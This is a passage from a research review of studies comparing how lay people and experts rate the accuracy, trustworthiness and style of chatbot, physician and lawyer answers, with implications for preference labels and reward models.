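The three raters disagreed about which of ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors. The pharmacologist found errors in 39, the beginner in 32 and the advanced rater in 23. The beginner therefore found no factual errors in 38 of ChatGPT's answers, yet preferred ChatGPT's answer only once, which shows that a rater can miss an error in an answer and still choose the better one.

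It is less clear why the raters made those choices. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the service's, but the raters still preferred the physicians' answers. They thought ChatGPT's language was nearly as good as the physicians' but its information was poor. Despite the formal blinding, they correctly identified the AI's answers at least 98.6% of the time, and all three were authors of the paper, so some of their near-unanimous preference may reflect what they expected of ChatGPT.

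Some of ChatGPT's errors were serious. It described Actrapid, a type of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. A patient might well miss either mistake. But Krichevsky and colleagues had no lay raters, so their study can't show which answers patients would have chosen.

Experts can reach opposite verdicts on similar questions. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of a similar service, in which evaluators judged GPT-3.5's answers at least as good as physicians' on 39 of 49 questions, and GPT-4's on 48 of 49. Those evaluators were neither blind nor independent. Someone who treats expert labels as correct would draw different conclusions about GPT-3.5 from the two studies.

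### Patients and specialists who disagreed about accuracy

In most of these studies, patients never rated accuracy, so researchers had to infer from trust or helpfulness whether patients had noticed errors. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, had patients and specialists rate accuracy on the same scale. They took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, which causes lasting inflammation of the gut, and asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, adding up to three prompts when it misunderstood a question. Three specialists and three patients then compared the answers without knowing the source.

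Across 1,578 choices, the six raters preferred ChatGPT's answers 48.4% of the time. Neither the specialists nor the patients saw a difference in overall quality, and both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The specialists rated the book's answers slightly more accurate than ChatGPT's, while the patients rated ChatGPT's slightly more accurate.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a reversal on accuracy itself, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only three people, so one person's habits could produce the result. The specialists' preference had a p-value of 0.02, and the researchers dismissed a similar value of 0.03 for empathy because they had run so many tests. All three specialists were authors of the paper. Some of the book's content came from a hospital where members of the team worked, so they may have recognised its approach. Two of the six raters said near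 the end that they could tell the two styles apart.

Yan and colleagues report the choices of all six raters together, so patients may have rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than the specialists did without choosing them more often. Preference labels would record only the choices.

The ratings suggest how patients might misjudge accuracy. Raters' scores for the accuracy and completeness of ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.76, and the researchers describe a "more words, more reason" effect. A specialist can notice when an otherwise thorough answer omits how long a drug takes to work or when to monitor the patient, and one specialist complained about such omissions. A patient who doesn't know what is missing may treat thoroughness as a sign of accuracy. The correlation combines both groups' ratings, so it can't show that patients relied on completeness more than specialists did.

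### Patients who trusted the chatbot less than oncologists did

Cancer patients in China trusted a chatbot too little on the most consequential questions, contrary to the common picture of lay raters as too trusting. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025; the lead author is not the Bai of Anthropic's RLHF paper) collected 4,257 real message exchanges between cancer patients and 17 oncologists. They gave GPT-4 the patients' side of each exchange and compared its replies with the oncologists'. They deleted the chatbot's disclaimers and showed raters the replies in random order, but did not test whether raters could still guess the source.

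Three other oncologists rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety. Twenty cancer patients rated them for completeness and trustworthiness, and both panels rated empathy. The researchers divided the messages into patient education, such as explaining a scan result, and medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment.

| | Patient education | Medical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists: chatbot | 92.4% | 96.9% |
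| Fully accurate, according to oncologists: physicians | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients: chatbot | 78% | 51% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients: physicians | 77% | 93% |

The oncologists found somewhat more errors in the chatbot's replies than in the physicians', on both education and decisions. Patients trusted the chatbot's replies as much as the physicians' on education and far less on decisions, although the accuracy gap was, if anything, smaller for decisions. Their trust therefore didn't follow the oncologists' judgement of accuracy in either category. A reward model trained on these patients' labels would have learned to score the chatbot's treatment advice well below the physicians', even though the oncologists saw only a small difference.

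The paper reports a statistically significant accuracy gap for decisions (p < 0.001) but not for education (p = 0.39). An ordinary chi-square test on the published counts gives roughly p = 0.1 for decisions and p = 0.001 for education, so the published p-values look wrong. The percentages in the table don't depend on these p-values.

The patients may have had good reasons for their distrust. The oncologists who wrote replies often knew the patient, while the chatbot had only what the patient had typed. When a patient with a history of breast cancer reported lasting back pain, the chatbot attributed it to muscles or joints, whereas a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A reply with no false statements can still fail to address the patient's own case, and patients probably notice that. They rated only 65% of the chatbot's decision replies at least moderately complete,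 compared with 88% of the physicians'. The oncologists who judged the replies considered almost all of them, from both sources, fully complete.

A few people's habits could also have shaped these results, because there were only 20 patients and each rated replies to about 426 messages. All were unpaid volunteers in treatment who had exchanged messages with an oncologist before, so although they were lay raters, they had a better idea of what a good reply looks like than most crowdworkers would.

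The panels disagreed even more about empathy. For education messages, the oncologists rated 76% of the chatbot's replies great or excellent for empathy, compared with 6% of the physicians'. The patients slightly preferred the physicians on education and strongly preferred them on decisions. The specialists, rather than the patients, may have been impressed by style here. In the cancer study, Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists mistook the chatbot's extra reassurance and lifestyle advice for empathy, while patients found the long replies confusing.

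Richter and colleagues pooled four other studies and estimated that patients rated AI answers about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' answers, which is a large difference. But their review misreports Yan and colleagues' overall quality ratings as empathy ratings, and the patients in Yan's study found the doctors' answers more empathetic. The pooled estimate also doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

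Lay raters don't all favour chatbots. Richter and colleagues describe a study of 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis who found ChatGPT's answers slightly more empathetic than neurologists' but were no more satisfied with them. Patients with a university education were less likely to prefer ChatGPT. In another study, lay people rated their satisfaction with replies to patient messages at 3.96 for GPT-4 and 3.05 for physicians. Developers who recruit different lay raters could therefore end up with different reward models, even if they use the same questions.

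### Ratings of more recent models

The studies so far used models from 2022 to 2024. Two 2026 preprints report reactions to newer models, but neither allows a simple comparison of lay raters with experts.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 30 posts from AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Physicians rated medical accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, potential harm and whether the answer showed the right degree of urgency. Lay people rated whether they could act on the answer, how easy it was to understand and how much they trusted it.

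The two groups used different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. The researchers instead calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings across the 90 answers, which can show whether lay people tend to trust the answers that physicians find accurate. Nobody was asked to pick between two answers, so the correlation can't show which one a lay person would choose.

The design does have an advantage over most of the earlier studies. Every answer came from an AI, as in most preference data, so differences between doctors and chatbots don't complicate the ratings. If the lay raters had also chosen the best of the three answers to each post, the researchers could have compared those choices with the physicians' accuracy marks and counted how often the lay raters preferred a less accurate answer.

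Barone and colleagues compared physicians' answers with answers from several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models wrote their own answers in one condition and rewrote the physician's answer in another. No model surpassed the physicians on measures of medical knowledge, but patients consistently preferred the rewritten versions for clarity and emotional tone.

The paper describes only the patient side as human and calls the expert side a "simulated expert assessment", so this apparent split between experts and patients is poor evidence about what physicians think. The two results are also compatible, since a physician's answer can contain the best information and still be hard for a patient to follow.

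The rewriting condition is more useful because it changes style while trying to keep the content. The rewritten answers had a similarity in meaning to the originals of up to 0.93, where 1 means identical. If the content was the same, patients who preferred the rewritten version made no mistake, and a reward model that learned their preference would be learning something useful. The researchers acknowledge, however, that their similarity measure doesn't detect small factual errors such as a wrong dose. A rewrite that changed "four hours" to "two hours" in an answer about paracetamol could still score as nearly identical.

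None of these medical studies had lay people discuss their own symptoms with the chatbot, which is a separate problem from rating a finished answer. The studies also don't show whether lay raters would choose correctly between a right and a wrong answer from a 2026 model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be harder for lay raters to notice.

### Advice from lawyers and language models

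There is less evidence on legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 lay people in total, comparing advice from lawyers with advice from a large language model. In the first two, participants were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden. In the third, participants were better than chance at identifying which advice came from the model.

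Participants in this study could tell the two apart, unlike those in the HealthTap study, whose guesses were no better than chance. The model's text had features that distinguished it. Participants may have preferred its advice because they liked those features or because they found the advice itself more useful.

The experiments measured participants' willingness to act on the advice and their ability to recognise its source. Neither measure shows whether a lawyer would consider the advice sound, so the study can't show that participants favoured bad advice over good. The lawyer-written version wasn't necessarily better, because professionals also write poor answers. In the German medical study, specialists judged GPT-4's answers more correct than those of the doctors on the website.

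To find reversals in legal advice, researchers would need lawyers to rate the same advice without knowing its source. They would also need to allow for reasonable disagreement, since whether a tenant should withhold rent, for example, can depend on the wording of the lease and the tenant's tolerance for risk. Until someone does this, the result shows that lay people are willing to rely on a language model's legal advice, but not whether they should.

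### The studies side by side

In the table, "diverged" means only that lay people and experts judged the answers differently. Several studies had no way to determine which group was right.

| Study | Model | Lay raters | Experts | Blind? | Did the groups diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 | 294 people over three experiments | 4 physicians for the accuracy grades, 6 others for the blind retest | Lay raters yes, except in the label experiment; accuracy grades no; retest yes | Partly. Lay raters put accurate AI answers above doctors' answers; blind physicians rated AI and doctors about equally |
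| Armbruster and colleagues | GPT-4 | 64 patients | 15 specialists | Yes | Not overall, since both favoured ChatGPT. Patients did not mark down the 16 answers that specialists flagged |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | None | 3 physicians | Formally, but they recognised almost every AI answer | No lay raters to compare |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 3 patients | 3 specialists | Yes, though two raters noticed the difference in style | Slightly on accuracy, not on overall quality |
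| Bai and colleagues (cancer messages) | GPT-4 | 20 patients | 3 oncologists | Source hidden, but no check on guessing | Yes. Patients trusted the chatbot much less on treatment decisions, and the panels disagreed on empathy |
| Afolabi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 people | 5 physicians | Yes, to which model wrote the answer | Different scales, so no direct comparison |
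| Barone and colleagues | Several, including GPT-5 | Patients | Simulated | Not comparable, because the expert side was simulated | No reliable expert ratings to compare |
| Schneiders and colleagues | A large language model | 288 people over three experiments | Lawyers wrote the comparison advice | Source hidden in the main comparison | No expert ratings to compare |

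## Experiments with planted errors and altered tone

The programming and medical studies mostly compared answers by different authors, so the answers differed in many ways at once. A rater who preferred ChatGPT's answer might have liked its length, tidiness, politeness or content, and her choice doesn't show which.

In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 American adults pairs of articles, matched for length, that debunked the same false claim about COVID-19. A professional fact-checker wrote one article in each pair and a language model (GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral) wrote the other. About 62% preferred the model's article. Software had scored the models' articles as less certain in tone, but they also used more complex language and fewer persuasive techniques, and readers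 said they liked the clear structure and neutral tone. Any of these differences could have produced the preference, so the result doesn't show that readers like caution.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing one property of an answer and keeping the rest the same. The two paracetamol answers differ in both polish and correctness, so separating the two would take four versions: polished and right, polished and wrong, plain and right, and plain and wrong. If raters score the two polished versions equally, they aren't responding to the advice about timing. If they prefer polished to plain when the advice is identical, they are responding to polish.

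### Answers with deliberate mistakes

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 questions that an ordinary person could judge, such as how to deal with stress. Six versions were about 100 words long. One of these was correct, and three contained factual errors: one minor error, about three minor ones, or about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but imitated a learner of English, with either spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The remaining six versions repeated these variations in about 50 words. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they wanted.

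Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a combination of yoga and flute-playing called "Floga".

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 crowdworkers compared every pair of versions in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They picked the better answer or declared a tie. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, attended two tutorials and judged a sample of 200 of the same comparisons. The group was not chosen for knowledge of the subjects in the questions, so its members are careful, educated readers rather than subject experts.

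The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every version starts at 1,000 and gains or loses points with each comparison. A version rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a version rated B, with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%.

| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
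|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| About three major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Three major errors lowered the crowd's rating of a long answer by 66 points, while cutting a correct answer to half its length lowered it by 121. The experts' ratings fell by 270 points for the errors and 133 for the shorter length. The crowd therefore rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, by a margin that implies an expected score of about 58% for the flawed answers. The expert ratings imply about 31%.

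The crowd's side of this reversal looks solid, since each crowd rating rests on 880 comparisons. The experts' side is less certain, because each of their ratings rests on only about 33 comparisons, which by a rough calculation leaves a typical error of around 50 points. Their 270-point penalty for major errors is much larger than that, but their 137-point preference for the short correct answer over the long one with major errors could be considerably smaller than measured.

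The experts also favored longer answers. They rated a long answer with one minor error 108 points above a short correct one, about the same margin as the crowd's 104. They rated a long answer with three minor errors about the same as the short correct one. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a 100-word answer contains more useful advice than a 50-word one, and a reader may sensibly accept an invented name to get it. Length experiments therefore change how much information an answer contains as well as how it looks.

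Wu and Aji's abstract reports that judges favoured answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones, but this depends heavily on the judge. The crowd rated long ungrammatical answers about the same as those with major errors (1015 against 1025), while the experts rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher. GPT-4 and Claude-1, also used as judges, did penalise bad grammar more than major errors. GPT-4 also rated a long answer with three minor errors above a short correct one, which matters now that AI models supply many preference labels.

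### Whether raters missed the errors or forgave them

A crowdworker might prefer the long flawed answer because she didn't notice the flaws, or because she noticed and thought the rest made up for them. Wu and Aji's follow-up distinguished these explanations by having people rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, so nobody had to weigh accuracy against length.

The crowd did little better. On accuracy alone, the long correct answers scored 1056 and the long answers with major errors scored 1030, which implies that the crowd preferred the correct one only about 54% of the time. Among short answers the gap was eight points. The experts' gaps were 217 and 253 points. So most of the crowd either didn't notice that ten cups of coffee is bad advice for stress or didn't read closely.

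Lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason, given the questions. The experts had attended tutorials and spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Some crowdworkers may have clicked almost at random, which would also explain why the ratings based on their choices stayed close to 1,000. Their preference for longer answers showed up despite this noise, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn that preference much more strongly than it would learn to avoid false statements.

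Even the experts' accuracy ratings varied with length and grammar. They rated long answers with one minor error (1090) above short correct answers (1040), and poor grammar lowered their rating of long correct answers from 1180 to 1076. GPT-4, asked only about accuracy, rated the short correct answers above the long ones with a minor error.

### The same questions answered cautiously and assertively

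Length and grammar are easy to change without altering the facts, but tone is harder. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to change it by giving chatbots hidden instructions. Under one instruction, the model had to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Under another, it had to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two further instructions were to use very simple or very complex language. The 2023 models, which included Llama 2 and Cohere's Command, summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

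Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific marked each answer for several kinds of error and were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. Because the hidden instructions might change how many mistakes a model actually made, the three researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true rate.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
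|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, about a fifth as many in answers in the model's normal tone, and under a tenth as many in assertive ones. The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the user's request. Crowdworkers found this fault in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

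A confident tone probably does hide mistakes, but this result doesn't prove it, because the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Models told to be cautious also refused far more often (24% against 3.5% normally), and the researchers had to leave out the refusals. When asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Command gave a method for ordinary gin instead, and the assertive version gave a different recipe from the normal one. Raters never saw the same mistake in two tones, so the errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot whatever the tone. The researchers also concede that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. A little bias could account for part of the effect, but with gaps this large, it would take a lot to account for all of it.

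Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run in either direction, since people may perceive a good answer as more confident. A cautious answer would also deserve a lower rating if it left out needed content, such as half of a recipe.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers, and a different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The estimate relied on errors the first group had spotted. If they missed most of the errors, as the later experiment suggests, the estimate can't show whether raters didn't notice factual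 errors or didn't care much about them, though it is usually taken to mean that they didn't care much.

Raters' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. When the researchers showed them an irrelevant answer, which the model had written to a different question, raters marked it as factually wrong more often, even though its facts were no less accurate than usual.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

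Psychologists had already run this kind of experiment on people with different levels of training. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people struggle to take another person's point of view and assume others know what they know. The bad one was circular, saying only that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half the explanations also contained a logically irrelevant remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe.

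The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts, and all three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings, and they found good explanations less satisfying when it was included.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported critics' worry that the added text may have hidden the circularity of the bad explanations. The explanations might also have seemed better because they were longer, but several later experiments ruled out length as the only cause.

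Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, dealt with part of the objection by putting the neuroscience in a separate sentence, which left the wording of the explanation unchanged. They recruited 430 people, from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and preregistered their predictions. Good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and circular ones 0.20. The effect of the neuroscience sentence fell steadily as training rose.

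According to the published coefficients, adding an irrelevant sentence raised ratings from people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a real one. The sentence made almost no difference for people with a science degree, and it lowered ratings from neuroscientists. These figures assume that the effect changes by the same amount at each step in expertise. Individual ratings also varied widely, and some experts gave circular explanations two or three points.

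The same team ran a simpler version in lectures to 887 biology and biochemistry students, using only the finding about overestimating what others know. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and they rated the two circular versions nearly the same. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, which is a reason for caution about the three-person panels and twelve-person user studies common in chatbot research.

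*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, found that adding neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, though the effect is typically small or moderate. The effect was stronger when the same people judged material both with and without neuroscience. That design is closer to how raters produce preference labels than judging a single text.

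*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested which explanation people choose when they see two side by side, which those averages don't measure. According to a summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, which mistakenly credits the experiment to the 2008 paper, people generally picked the good explanation except when the bad one contained neuroscience and the good one didn't. In that case, people may have split evenly rather than preferred the bad explanation.

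Other researchers had reported a broader effect, in which people prefer any explanation with irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological process. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments, in some cases with identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. So the evidence supports the claim that neuroscience in particular makes explanations more appealing, but does not yet support the same claim about technical vocabulary in general.

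### Why a smooth or confident answer might seem true

Two mechanisms could link these results. People may treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. They may also treat confidence as a sign of competence, assuming that someone who sounds sure has reason to be.

Hosking and colleagues cite Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) on ease of processing, who found that people consider non-native speakers less credible. One explanation is that listeners mistake the effort of following an accent for doubt about the content. Wu and Aji's learner-English answers look like a written equivalent. Bad grammar lowered a correct answer's score with the crowd by 76 points, slightly more than three major factual errors did, and both the crowd and the experts also rated it less accurate. Typos may have hurt the HealthTap doctors in Shekar and colleagues' study in the same way.

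Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study reported about as many factual errors when models wrote in short, simple words as when they used long technical ones. If easier reading always made answers seem more accurate, raters should have reported fewer errors in the simple ones. The evidence fits a penalty for broken language better than a bonus for simple language. Chatbots almost never make grammatical mistakes, so that penalty rarely affects a choice between two chatbot answers.

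Of the experiments here, Hosking and colleagues' is the best test of whether people mistake confidence for competence in chatbot answers, though its reservations about content apply. Readers in the COVID-19 study preferred articles that sounded less certain, so people don't always prefer a confident tone. A cleaner experiment would show people a hedged and a confident version of the same wrong sentence, and a reward model could score both.

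*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews evidence that people's feeling of having understood something often has little to do with whether the explanation is accurate. This is a more general reason to expect trouble with ratings, which mostly record that feeling. People also prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or attach an empty label to a phenomenon.

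### Which cue, and for whom

Of the cues in these experiments, irrelevant neuroscience has the best causal support, because experimenters added it without changing the logic of the explanation and many teams found the effect. Its relevance is narrow, since most chatbot answers don't mention the brain. For ordinary chatbot answers, length has the largest measured effect on which answer people choose, but longer answers usually contain more content. Assertive tone is the most worrying of the three because raters complained less as the number of errors rose in the one experiment that altered it, though its effect is also the least cleanly isolated.

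Expertise in the subject seems to remove the pull of neuroscience on average, and the most highly trained people react against it, but expertise doesn't make anyone immune. Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that people with more training were better at telling a real explanation from a circular one. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), however, found a much wider gap between ratings of the two (1.53 against −0.66, as Väth and colleagues report it) among 580 people with graduate training in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* General education and care, which Wu and Aji's experts had, greatly increased the penalty for major errors but barely reduced the preference for longer answers.

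The experimenters assigned the cue at random but could not do the same with expertise. Besides knowing more about the frontal lobe, neuroscientists differ from novices in age, schooling and interest in the task. Wu and Aji's experts, like the Purdue labellers, may simply have read more carefully.

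## Whether time, search tools or payment help non-experts catch errors

A lay rater could miss the wrong interval between paracetamol doses because she skimmed the answer, had no way to check it, or knows too little about medicines to see that the interval matters. If she skimmed, a developer could pay raters for correct labels. If she couldn't check the answer, a search engine and more time should help. If she lacks knowledge, she may search and still not recognise evidence that the answer is wrong, so the developer would have to recruit people who know the subject.

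Most of the relevant experiments measured whether people accept an AI's advice, so they are better evidence about why people miss errors than about which of two answers people prefer.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the company Modulo Research, reports two experiments in which people judged an AI's answers to questions outside their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

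In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without chatbots and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help check its answer.

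GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers got 74% right without the list of suggestions and 73% with it, so they would have done as well by copying GPT-4. Many may have mostly copied it, since scores in the group without the list varied little (a standard deviation of four percentage points). The list may have failed partly because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

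Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, including the wrong ones, though confidence in those rose less. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims around it. Someone checking the polished paracetamol answer could make the same mistake by confirming that it is right about how quickly the drug reaches its peak, then trusting what it says about the second dose.

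A separate group of ten people answered the questions by web search alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers, and got 73% right. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 freelancers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any freelancer, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. GPT-4's answers may have helped people who search poorly and held back those who search well, but the group was too small to establish this, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

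Fact-checking is closer to rating work, and there too the results depended on what raters saw. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were accurate with help from an AI assistant. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant had misjudged. Raters who saw only search results or only the evidence did slightly better than unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance. Search tools may therefore help more when they leave the verdict to the rater.

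### Paying for correct answers

Recchia and colleagues changed the pay partway through their second experiment. The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The other 39 could also earn $15 for most of the questions they got right. Accuracy without the list was 74% under both schemes. With the list, it was 72% under flat pay and 75% when the bonus was available. The instructions changed too, so this is only a rough test of the effect of payment.

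Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) assigned payment at random in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly.

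In the first two experiments, participants were not paid for accuracy. They declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it in the first experiment, and 44% and 3% in the second. The other three experiments compared participants who had no money at stake with participants who gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
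|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined, Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined, Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In Study 2, when there were no stakes, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. In Study 3, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and in Study 4 the AI's advice appeared automatically.

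The stakes did help people who had AI. They asked for advice less often and got five to seven more answers right per hundred. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI and no money at stake. In Studies 3 and 4 the stakes did nothing for the accuracy of people without AI, presumably because money can't make someone remember a uniform they never noticed. (One sentence in the paper says that payment helps only when AI advice is unavailable, but the figures show the opposite.)

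With these stakes, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. In Study 4, participants with AI got 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, so they lost about 39 cents each over the six questions. Participants without AI lost about 4 cents. The sums were small, but the possible gain of 60 cents was more than the basic fee of £0.30, so a lack of incentive is unlikely to explain the result. Larger payments might still have more effect.

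Developers who ask raters to skip questions beyond their competence, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, rely on raters being willing to say "I don't know", and that willingness nearly disappeared here. Study 4 is closest to the raters' situation, because raters always see the AI's answers. But raters are judging the answers rather than asking the AI for help, and they may read them more suspiciously.

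### What the participants already knew

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations to three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, one read correct AI-generated explanations, and one read misleading ones, which often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion.

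*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students' diagnostic accuracy was 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 and 1.92. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way.

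Questions in this style usually have four or five options, so 21% is close to what guessing would give. The students had little knowledge to check an explanation against. Among students given misleading explanations, 70% of wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% among students given no explanation. Students therefore chose the promoted option about 64% of the time after reading a misleading explanation, and about 20% of the time without one.

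Oddly, correct explanations barely moved anyone towards the correct option, perhaps because they pointed to an answer less directly. The journal had also released the manuscript before editing, with a warning that it might contain errors. The evidence that misleading explanations do harm is stronger than the evidence that correct ones don't help, particularly since *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a language model did better than both unaided students and the model alone.

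*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger experiment in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Plain-language explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its mistakes more than experienced doctors did. This is good evidence that lack of knowledge matters, because people at every level saw the same kind of explanation.

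Expertise offers only limited protection. Physicians in the skin study also deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, summarises a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, but those given advice with serious errors planted by the researchers scored significantly lower than the others.

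### Choosing among an AI's suggestions

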